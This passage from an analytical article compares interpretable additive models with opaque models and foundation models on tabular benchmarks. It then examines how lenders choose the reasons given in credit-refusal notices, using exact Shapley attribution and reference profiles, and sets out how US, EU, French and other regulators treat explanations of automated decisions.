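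A broader benchmark is less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on a collection of 51 datasets by Elo, a rating from chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. It also defines improvability, which is how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, as a percentage averaged over the datasets. A lower improvability is better. TabArena's results for single tuned models include:

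| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1236 | 15.0% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1450 | 9.0% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1475 | 7.8% |

By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. Its error is roughly 8% lower, since (1 − 0.150)/(1 − 0.078) is about 0.92. If the error is one minus the AUROC, that would raise an AUROC of 0.800 to about 0.816.

Foundation models have since widened the gap. On the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), published in November, TabPFN-3.5 has an Elo of 1859 and an improvability of 7.6%, while a tuned and averaged set of LightGBM models has 1410 and 17.1%. This means TabPFN-3.5 makes about 10% less error than the boosted trees. Together with the gap between boosted trees and EBMs, this suggests that TabPFN-3.5 makes about 16% less error than an EBM, although that estimate combines two separate leaderboards. *TabPFN-3.5*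 (2026) reports a similar lead over boosted trees on the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a number.

Older comparisons, which did not test the newest models, found smaller gains. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found an improvement over boosted trees of typically less than one percentage point of accuracy on four datasets, and *TabTune* (2025) found an improvement of two to four points.

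In the 2025 paper, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had not made progress on many noisy problems because they can't. The TabArena results show that this is too strong as a general claim about tabular data. It still fits the heart-attack survey well, where the outcome is hard to predict and the foundation model led the EBM by 0.001.

The choice of readable model also matters. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a version of TabPFN to find important interactions, then gave four of them to an EBM. On small datasets where the task was to predict a number, the average ranks (1 is best) were 1.63 for TabPFN, 2.26 for this EBM, 3.30 for XGBoost, 4.33 for linear regression and 4.78 for a single decision tree. An opaque model can therefore help build a readable one without making any of the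 decisions. In Billa and colleagues' comparison of readable methods on 216 datasets, EBMs were clearly ahead at predicting numbers but only slightly ahead at classification.

### Images, text and speech

Additive models do badly when an input has no fixed meaning. A single pixel is little evidence of whether a photo shows a bird, and the word "good" means something different after "not". If a word starts a tenth of a second later in a recording, every number in the file can change. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance where interactions among many inputs dominate, although they remain competitive on tabular data.

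Complex networks dominate image and language tasks, and a scorecard over pixels or words is not a serious alternative. The argument that many good models exist, and that one of them is probably simple, is also weaker for these tasks because there is little noise; as Rudin points out, a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair.

Rudin describes a partly readable neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities, so a user can read off exactly how much each comparison contributed. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so the user can see which parts matched without knowing why the network scored them as similar.

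### Objections and replies

**Correlated inputs can make the curves misleading.** Half of the earlier customers have both a high balance and high utilization, and half have neither. A model that adds 10 to the risk score for a high balance and subtracts 6 for high utilization gives them all the same scores as a model that only adds 4 for high utilization. For an applicant with both, the first model's exact attributions are 5 and −3, as if high utilization made a loan safer. The lender can drop one of the inputs or require that higher utilization never lower the risk. The lender must still choose among equally accurate models, and *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have very different curves.

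Correlations can also hide unequal treatment. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' EBM detected 75.4% of past heart attacks in women and 89.0% in men. Averaged over five runs, the gap was 12.8 percentage points. Removing every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other inputs were related to sex. Also adjusting the model's constant for each sex reduced it to 1.0 point. XGBoost had almost the same initial gap, so the EBM's readable form did not cause it. Because the EBM was readable, the researchers could see which terms combined sex with age, general health and smoking, and edit them directly.

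**Large additive models are hard to read.** Standard EBM software includes up to five pair terms per input by default, so a model with 30 inputs could have 150 two-dimensional charts. Koike adds that many of the curves are too irregular to check against what experts know. Koike's method, BAM, allows only terms shaped like a single hill or valley over two inputs. For one Titanic passenger, the three terms in a BAM model were 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, so nearly all of the prediction came from the term for age and class. This restriction made BAM less accurate on the bike data, where its error with 15 terms was 66.0, compared with 49.4 for the EBM with pair terms.

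The size of the model matters more to an auditor, who has to check every curve, than to an applicant, who needs only the attributions for one case. Those attributions remain exact and take little computation even when the model is large.

**Engineered inputs can hide a model's complexity.** A lender could run a neural network on an applicant's bank transactions and put its output on a scorecard as "spending score, 3 points". The attribution would be exact, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. Rudin assumes meaningful inputs, so the lender should be able to trace each one to facts that the applicant can check. Utilization passes this test because it is the balance divided by the limit. The formula also has to be available. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if it were not a trade secret.

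**A small loss of accuracy can affect many people.** Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their models unchanged to the next year's survey. The EBM and CatBoost identified almost the same share of people with past heart attacks, 85.9% and 85.8%, but the EBM correctly cleared 65.6% of the people without one, compared with CatBoost's 66.1%. The EBM therefore raised roughly 2,000 more false alarms among about 407,000 such people. The loss can also be larger. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one, and concludes that an opaque model with explanations can work well. In *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues similarly argue that better performance may justify a model with limited explainability if there are adequate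 safeguards.

Rudin replies that reading a model helps people find errors that matter more for accuracy than the choice of algorithm. In the heart-attack data, two inputs that could reveal the diagnosis had raised every model's apparent AUROC by about 0.05, more than 50 times the gap between the EBM and CatBoost. This is only a partial reply, because a developer could also find such inputs with fast attributions on an opaque model. If an opaque model still does better after such checks, a hospital or lender has to weigh the gain in accuracy against the value of being able to read the model. It should measure that gain on its own data, against a carefully built additive model with pair terms, because a comparison with a linear model or a single decision tree would overstate the gain.

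## Choosing the reasons given for a credit refusal

A lender that refuses a loan has to send a letter giving a few reasons for its model's score. In the US, the same rules apply to the letter whether the model is a scorecard or a large tree ensemble.

### What the notice must contain

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The statement must give the principal reasons, and the lender cannot just write that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or did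 not meet its internal standards.

The official commentary on the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is more exact about decisions based on a credit score:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness. CFPB's example is "age of automobile".
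- There is no fixed number of reasons, but CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The reasons also have to come from the stage of the process that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the notice must give the employee's reasons. If the lender refuses everyone who has declared bankruptcy, the notice must give the bankruptcy as a reason, whatever an attribution of the score would show. A lender also cannot rely on the "key factors" that US law requires it to disclose with a credit score it has used, because these explain the score rather than the refusal.

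CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed other parts of Regulation B. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programmes for particular groups. GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed on 29 October against all three changes.

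Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the notice requirements remain in force, as does the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. The notices are partly meant to deter such treatment. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 guidance that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms, but the withdrawal did not change the regulation itself.

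### The commentary's own methods

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons, though the CFPB does not require any particular method. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The lender then names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

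On a scorecard, a factor's shortfall from the comparison group's average is its exact Shapley value relative to that group, with the sign reversed because more points mean less risk. The CFPB accepts both methods, which differ only in the comparison group, but that difference can change the reasons given. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of credit history and 20 for utilization. If applicants who just passed average 25 and 30, history has the larger shortfall, 15 points against 10. If all applicants average 22 and 35, utilization has the larger shortfall, 15 points against 12.

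When inputs interact, a factor no longer has its own points to compare with an average, so the lender first has to decide how to divide the joint effects among the factors.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues, who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed using Shapley values for this. Their procedure, for which the bank later filed a patent application, works as follows:

1. The lender groups inputs that measure much the same thing into factors it can describe to an applicant.
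2. It picks an approved applicant, real or constructed, as the reference.
3. For every subset of the factors, it runs the model on the hybrid of applicant and reference.
4. It computes the Shapley values from these outputs, usually on the log-odds scale, and names the factors with the largest values.

Shapley values computed against a single reference are called baseline Shapley values. They need no averaging over a population and no sampling, so they are exact if the lender runs the model on every subset of features.

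Nair and colleagues grouped related inputs in a test on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. They trained a neural network on ten inputs and refused applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 85.8%. Before grouping, the largest attribution values for this applicant were 1.850 for the number of accounts at least 30 days past due, 1.712 for the amount past due and 1.565 for credit age. A notice with two reasons would therefore have mentioned late payments twice and left out credit age. After grouping, late payments had a value of 4.476 and credit age 1.785, so the notice would name both. Grouping also cut the number of subsets from 1,024 to 32.

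They also constrained the network so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower the predicted risk. Without this constraint, a notice might give a reason that makes no sense to anyone who knows about credit. The constraint did not reduce accuracy here, since the constrained network had an AUROC of 0.797 on new cases, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained one.

Nair and colleagues were less happy with tree ensembles. A tree's output jumps at each split, so two almost identical applicants on either side of a split can get different scores, and the researchers saw no way to justify that difference to the person refused. The jumps are small in an ensemble of many trees, but the same problem remains.

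### Exact reasons from a boosted tree model

One of the Wells Fargo researchers has since applied the procedure to boosted trees. The simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov has six groups of inputs, so exact attribution requires 64 model runs for each of 50 references, or 3,200 runs per refused applicant. At a million runs a second, this takes about three milliseconds. Sampling subsets instead would save almost no time and could put the wrong reason in the refusal letter.

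The 50 references were drawn at random from customers whose log-odds of default were at most 0.3 below the cut-off. Each of the five simulation runs had between 2,199 and 2,564 such customers. If the lender defines the reference as all of them, values computed from 50 are only estimates. Using all of them would take at most 164,096 model runs, which is still under a fifth of a second at the same speed, so a lender with six feature groups can avoid this sampling error too.

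Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the formula that generated the defaults, so they could compare the reasons from the fitted model with those from the true risks. When both were calculated against the same references, the leading group matched for 93.2% of refused applicants. In the other cases, the exact attribution correctly described a model that was somewhat wrong about the applicant. The notice should still give the model's reasons, because the lender has to disclose the factors it scored.

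A group may be too broad to serve as a reason. Revolving credit, for instance, covers the applicant's balance, limit and utilization. The regulation requires a specific reason, but a large value for the group doesn't show whether the notice should mention a high balance, a low limit or high utilization. The lender needs another rule to choose the wording, and that rule must keep the three figures consistent with one another.

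### Which approved applicant to compare with

The reference in the Wells Fargo example used the 75th percentile of each input and had a predicted default probability of 1.6%, compared with a cut-off of 25%. Another refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%. On the log-odds scale, this applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure divided up the whole gap between the applicant and the reference, which was 3.24, almost 15 times as much. It attributed 1.93 to credit age and 1.01 to three recent credit inquiries. The model's response to inquiries was close to linear, so one fewer inquiry would have lowered the log-odds by about 0.34, probably enough for approval. But the notice would first list credit age, which the applicant can improve only by waiting.

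Nair and colleagues consider their method compatible with any reference and discuss several. One is the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, which shows the smallest change that would have led to approval. But they caution that the boundary is itself an estimate, and that a lender may find it hard to explain its reasons to several customers at once if each applicant has a different reference.

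Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off. The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so it should compare the applicant with the standard for approval. One of the commentary's methods uses applicants who only just passed. A reference near the cut-off also shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying, while a comparison with excellent customers mostly shows how they differ from that group.

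The choice can replace the whole list of reasons. Take the applicant with a short history, high utilization, a delinquency and recent inquiries, whose log-odds are 9.5 above those of a clean profile, and suppose again that the lender refuses anyone above 6. The exact values against four approved references are:

| Problems the reference has | Its log-odds | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries |
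|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| History and utilization | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| History, delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries when the applicant is compared with the clean profile. But the approved profiles closest to the cut-off, at 5.5, all include a delinquency and inquiries, so only history and utilization can count in a comparison with them. If the cut-off were 5, the closest approved profile would be the one at 4, and the notice would again list delinquency and inquiries.

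A lender that has settled on near-passing customers must still decide which ones to use. Sudjianto and Burakov compared a random draw from this group with the 50 members most similar to the applicant, measuring similarity by how often the model's trees put a customer and the applicant in the same leaf. Switching between these policies changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants, far more than replacing the fitted model with the true risks did.

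They chose one applicant to describe in detail because the change was unusually large. This person had an account more than 90 days past due, used 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000, and had held credit for over 24 years.

| Group | Random near-passing references | Most similar near-passing references |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
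| Other three groups together | −0.44 | 0.01 |

The random references used 53% of their limits on average, the same as the applicant, so revolving credit hardly counted as a reason. Only 54% of them had any delinquency. The similar references all had a delinquency but used only 27% of their limits, so revolving credit became the main reason.

With the random references, a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and the age of the credit file. The file's age counts against the applicant only because the simulation deliberately treats young files as safer when utilization is high. A lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so it could give the second reason as "age of credit file", and the applicant would presumably conclude that 24 years was too short. That conclusion would be false even though the attribution is exact.

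Sudjianto and Burakov also calculated how much each group adds to the true risk once the rest of the record is known. Delinquency raised this applicant's log-odds by 2.01, revolving credit by 1.05 and file age by only 0.04. They warn that these figures are not adverse action reasons, because they describe the risk of default rather than the lender's score. The figures are still some evidence that the similar references gave this applicant the more useful list.

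The random draw is nevertheless closer to the method in the CFPB's commentary, which averages over applicants who just passed without selecting those who resemble the applicant. Selecting similar people also tends to hide serious problems those people share with the applicant. Whichever policy a lender prefers, it should commit to it before seeing any results. Otherwise it could try several references for each refusal and report the reasons it liked best.

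### When a joint effect hides the most useful reason

When the clean profile is the baseline, the applicant's notice names delinquency and inquiries. If the applicant successfully disputes the delinquency, the log-odds fall from 9.5 to 6.5, and the lender still refuses the loan. Removing the inquiries instead lowers the log-odds to 7, which is also a refusal. Correcting the utilization, which the notice does not mention, lowers them to 5.5, and the lender approves the loan. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilization entry were a mistake, this notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

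The omission comes from dividing the joint effect of 4 equally between history and utilization. Equal division is sensible if a principal reason is a factor with a large share of the gap, since assigning the full 4 to both factors would count it twice. But Regulation B does not define principal reasons this way, and the notice doesn't report shares. The notice is meant partly to help applicants find errors and improve their applications, and for that, the effect of correcting a factor matters more than its share.

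Shanklin and colleagues also worked out which test of faithfulness the Wells Fargo procedure implicitly optimizes. The test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, choosing the groups with KernelSHAP's weights. It then measures the correlation between how many of the factors named in the notice were replaced and how far the score fell. Among notices of a given length, the one naming the factors with the largest Shapley values always has the highest correlation. For this applicant, the correlation is 0.69 for a notice naming delinquency and inquiries and 0.43 for one naming history and utilization. The test is reasonable, but it averages over many combinations of changes, and the applicant may want to make only one.

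Ranking factors by how much the score would fall if the applicant corrected each one alone can also fail. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model that adds a penalty if either of two factors is adverse, and an applicant who has both. Correcting one factor leaves the penalty in place, so each has an individual effect of zero. Suppose the penalty is 4, for a delinquency or a public record such as a bankruptcy, and recent inquiries add 1. Ranking by individual effects would name only the inquiries, which account for 1 of the 5. The Shapley values are 2 for the delinquency, 2 for the public record and 1 for the inquiries, so they rank the delinquency and the public record first.

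A lender could also look for the pair of factors that would lower the score most if the applicant corrected both. Researchers use the same idea, under the name comprehensiveness, to test whether an explanation has picked out the inputs a prediction depends on. The three rules give these notices:

| Rule for choosing two reasons | Applicant with four problems | Applicant with the either-or penalty |
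|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | delinquency, inquiries | delinquency, public record |
| Largest individual corrections | history, utilization | inquiries only |
| Largest joint correction | delinquency, and either history or utilization | delinquency, public record |

Choosing the best pair works in both cases, although it leaves a tie between history and utilization. This method fails when any one of three problems triggers a penalty and the applicant has all three, because correcting two of them leaves the penalty in place. No rule based on a short list of corrections can avoid this failure for every model.

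These disagreements also affect how to read tests of explanation software. In 2023, the research organization FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess published a study of tools for producing adverse action notices. Shanklin and colleagues note that it assessed the disclosed reasons by different criteria. Two tools could each compute their own rule perfectly and still score differently, because a criterion based on individual corrections would favour one list of reasons and a criterion based on Shapley values would favour another. A lender using such a test to choose software should first check that the criterion matches what it wants its notices to do.

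The lender can compare the lists from all three rules without running the model again, because they all use the outputs it has already computed for the Shapley values. If a factor is missing from the Shapley list but correcting it alone would reverse the refusal, the lender can add it to the notice. For the applicant with four problems, the notice would then name all four, which is still within the number that the CFPB considers helpful.

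## What regulators require and when they should ask for more

US and EU rules require lenders to give refused applicants reasons or explanations, but none of the main rules prescribes an attribution method or limits its estimation error. An official who suspects a lender has ranked its reasons wrongly therefore has no standard figure to check the ranking against.

### United States

Regulation B requires US refusal notices to give specific and accurate principal reasons, whatever software the lender used to find them. The CFPB came closer to setting an accuracy requirement for explanation methods in a 2022 circular, a short statement of how it interprets the law. In a footnote, it warned lenders that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. A lender that relied on one still had to be able to validate its accuracy, and the CFPB thought this might be impossible for less interpretable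 models. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders to pick a reason from its sample list only if it described the actual reason.

When the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular, it left Regulation B unchanged but removed the only passage that dealt directly with approximation. That passage, a footnote, set no limit on the error.

Bank supervisors are concerned instead that a bad model can lose a bank money. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing this risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a wrong reason in a refusal letter matters mainly if it costs the bank money. The guidance is meant mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors will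 not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. For other models, it mentions "interpretability measures" once, saying that a bank that cannot easily assess a model's theory might use them or compare the model with other models. It doesn't name an attribution method, a reference or a tolerance.

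The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used to be more specific. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC called in its 2021 handbook for a judgment on whether a model was explainable enough for its use, and told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, rescinded that part of the handbook and the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, but for now US bank supervisors have less written guidance on explainability than they did in 2021.

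### European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" behind a significant decision that a computer makes alone. The leading judgment on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

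An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert thought the company should also list scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that she could check the information it gave her.

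The Court of Justice instead held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company also cannot refuse to explain because its model is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

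A lender can do this without attribution, for example by telling the refused applicant that correcting the utilization alone would have led to approval. Checking this takes one extra run of the model and involves no estimation error.

Such advice can become wrong if other facts change before the applicant can act on it. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who needs to raise an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving the money takes two years, and by then the applicant is 34, which the model may treat differently. They propose attaching an "explanation card" that states when the advice holds. In their example, which uses a decision tree fitted to German credit records, the advice is to save 100 marks. According to the card, this advice holds if the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a new job could change the decision.

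If sampling error puts the wrong factor at the top of an explanation, a customer could still argue that the explanation does not describe the procedure "actually applied". The Court did not consider this question, but it did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it had reported and the profile behind the refusal. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An expert could therefore recompute the company's attributions on the real model even if the customer never sees the model.

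The EU's AI Act imposes duties to explain AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides these duties into three layers. Developers must write technical documentation. Under Article 13, they must also give the organizations that use the system enough information to interpret its output. Under Article 86, those organizations must give a person affected by a decision "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

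Article 13 could have been stricter. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024) quotes a 2023 amendment that would have required developers to use "all technical means available", judged by the state of the art, to make the output interpretable. The final text left this out. It requires developers to state how accurate a system is, but not how accurate its explanations are.

These duties will also apply later than planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not mention Article 86, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, that article covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk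 do not apply until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right will have practical effect only from then, which seems the better reading.

If a bank puts a credit model into service before the December 2027 date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the bank or the developer significantly changes the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The GDPR right applies to both old and new models.

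Sovrano and colleagues also scored ten explanation methods against the Act. On a scale from 1 to 5, SHAP got 5 both for excluding irrelevant inputs and for including relevant ones, while LIME got 2 on each. SHAP's scores are for exact values, and they note that approximations such as KernelSHAP can be less faithful. The scores are expert opinions that the researchers revised from ChatGPT drafts, and they do not prove compliance. The 5s also look generous, since exact Shapley values in the earlier two-input tree gave all the credit to an input that could not change the output. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that explanation methods are inadequate for credit scoring and that the legal term "explanation" should be interpreted broadly.

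### France and the United Arab Emirates

French law comes unusually close to requiring feature attribution. Since 2016, a public body that uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone has had to explain, on request, how much the algorithm contributed, what data it used, where the data came from, and what operations it performed. The body must also disclose the algorithm's parameters and, where appropriate, how they were weighted for that person. The duty applies even when an official only considered the algorithm's output in making the decision, with exceptions for matters such as national security.

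For a scorecard, the weighting is the number of points on each line. A tree ensemble has no single weight for an input, because the effect of one input depends on the others. A Shapley value could serve as the weighting, but so could the effect of changing that input alone, and the two can rank the inputs differently. The French rule does not specify which one counts.

Under the United Arab Emirates central bank's 2022 standards, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, a bank must treat an outside supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Japan's guidance is more lenient and accepts that a bank may have to validate a supplier's model with the best information available. The difference matters because half of the firms in a 2024 UK survey only partly understood the AI they used, owing to outside suppliers. Banning supplier models that banks do not fully understand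 would prevent more harm than limiting attribution error, but it would exclude many products that banks now buy.

### Proposals from supervisors

A July 2025 paper on supervising AI from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that supervisors could allow a complex system only if the insurer also uses explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME. Where the risks are high or the tools have limitations, the insurer could consider a simpler model. It could also keep the simpler model for decisions and use the complex model only to challenge and refine the simpler one.

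This is sensible in general, but it leaves open what counts as a limitation. That matters in the paper's own example, where an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. Such percentages mean little without a reference profile. Delinquency accounts for 32% of the refused applicant's gap from a clean profile, but none of the gap from an approved profile that also has a delinquency and inquiries, where history and utilization account for 50% each. Percentages can also exceed 100. For the simulated applicant with 24 years of credit history, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a total gap of 1.76, or 106%, because other groups had negative values.

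Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors, would be more willing to accept a model that is hard to explain. Developers would first have to justify choosing it over a simpler one. A supervisor could then waive part of its explainability standard if the model performed "unambiguously and significantly better", the shortfall in explainability was limited, and the bank added safeguards. These include frequent tests of whether results are stable and repeatable, human oversight, and automatic shutoffs for extreme conditions.

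Repeatability is a weak safeguard for attributions because an estimate can have nearly the same error on every run, as happened with the clustered reference cases. A supervisor who grants a waiver should therefore ask for a comparison with exact values on at least a sample of cases.

For models that set a bank's minimum capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest restricting complex AI to certain kinds of risk or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Under the international Basel III rules, the floor is 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at €100 billion and its own model puts them at €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody can explain how the model works. No similar device protects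 a refused applicant, because the total number of refusals can be correct even when some of the people refused should have been accepted.

### Readable models and conflicting interests

Witzel and colleagues want policy to distinguish post hoc explanations from models that are explainable by design, especially for high-risk uses. They run a company that develops such models, and their paper uses one of its techniques as an example. The distinction is still useful, because under a rule that requires only "explainability", a scorecard and a LIME chart count equally.

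Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin make a stronger case for readable models in criminal justice. They argue that judges have too readily accepted secret or incomprehensible systems on the assumption that they are more accurate. Defendants have a right to challenge the evidence against them, which is difficult if neither their lawyers nor the judge can follow the calculation. Garrett and Rudin would therefore make readable models the norm and require the government to justify any exception.

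Sebastian Bordt and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2022 by considering the incentives of the people involved. A developer debugging a model wants to find its faults, but a lender explaining a refusal may prefer an explanation that discourages a complaint. Post hoc methods allow many defensible choices, and there is usually no single true explanation to compare the result with, so the applicant cannot tell whether the lender chose fairly. Whoever supplies the explanation can also manipulate it.

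The lender still chooses the reference when the computation is exact, so exactness alone does not answer this objection. Declaring the definition in advance removes much of that freedom, and exact values are then easy to audit. If an auditor recomputes them and the results differ by more than computer rounding, the lender has made an error or departed from its definition. With estimates, the difference may be due to chance. Even if the lender follows its definition, two runs of ten random orders each give the refused applicant different lists of two reasons about half the time.

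### Four possible requirements

A regulator who wants more than the present rules could require one of the following:

1. **A readable model.** The organization must use a scorecard, a short tree or list of rules, or an additive model that people can inspect.
2. **Exact values under a declared definition.** Before it makes any decisions, the organization files its value function, reference, output scale, groups of inputs and rule for ties. It then computes the attributions without sampling.
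3. **A certified approximation.** The organization may sample, but it must certify an error small enough to support the reasons it gives. It stores the model version, the reference cases, the sample size and the random seed, and it uses a seed that it could not choose.
4. **Outcome tests and an appeal.** The organization need not provide attributions. It must measure its errors, including those for different groups of people, and let a person with the power to reverse the decision review it.

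How well each requirement works depends on the decision:

| | Loan refusal | Bail decision | Medical image | Fraud alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | feasible, may lose accuracy | feasible, little known loss | impractical for raw images | feasible, but small losses add up |
| Exact values | milliseconds per case | feasible, harder to argue from than a scorecard | feasible only for a few large regions | seldom needed before a dispute |
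| Certified approximation | fallback for large models | adds an avoidable dispute | feasible, but of little use to the patient | useful for later review |
| Outcome tests and appeal | useful, but gives no reasons | incomplete outcomes | strongest option | strongest option for a paused payment |

### A loan refusal

A wrongly refused applicant may lose a home purchase or pay more elsewhere. This harm is serious but not irreversible, because the applicant can usually apply again. The applicant can also contest the decision with documents, such as a bank statement showing that a balance is wrong, but only if the notice names the factors that mattered.

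Computing time does not justify estimating the reasons here. In the earlier simulation with six groups of inputs, exact values for 100,000 refusals would take a little over five minutes with 50 reference customers, and under five hours with all the near-passing customers. The larger burden is on staff, who have to define the groups, document the reference and keep old versions of the model.

Exact attribution values under a stated definition are therefore a reasonable minimum for models that score tabular data. The regulator should also require the lender to report any single correction that would have reversed the refusal, which would also meet the Court of Justice's suggestion.

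Some lenders will have a neural network with dozens of inputs that they cannot sensibly group. A certified approximation could be acceptable for them, provided each list of reasons passes the earlier test, which compares the gap at the cut-off with the certified error.

The regulator could also require a readable model. This loses almost no accuracy on some datasets but a noticeable amount on others. Lower accuracy also harms applicants, since the lender refuses more people who would have repaid or approves more who will default. The proposal that developers justify a complex model fits this case well. A lender has little reason to use one unless it can show a gain in accuracy over a good additive model on its own data. If it can, exact values let it keep the more accurate model.

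Outcome testing alone would not satisfy Regulation B, because the applicant must receive reasons. It is still needed alongside exact attribution, which does not show when the model is wrong about a whole group of applicants.

### A bail decision

Someone held before trial can lose a job or custody of a child within days, and correcting the decision later cannot restore the lost time. Releasing the wrong person can also irreversibly harm a victim. The hearing may be short, so the defence needs an explanation it can check during the hearing.

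A scorecard makes that possible. A card like Rudin's adds one point for two or more prior arrests and another for five or more. A 30-year-old with five recorded arrests and no other points has a total of 2 and a predicted risk of 73.1%. If the lawyer can show that one of the arrests belongs to someone else with the same name, the total falls to 1 and the risk to 50%. The lawyer can also see that the card counts arrests, not convictions, and can argue that this is unfair.

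Exact Shapley values for an opaque model would help the lawyer much less. They would show how much the arrests contributed to the score, but not what the score would be with one arrest fewer. To find that out, someone would have to run the model again, and the company that owns it may not be in the courtroom. Approximate values would add a dispute over sampling error, which the hearing is too short to resolve.

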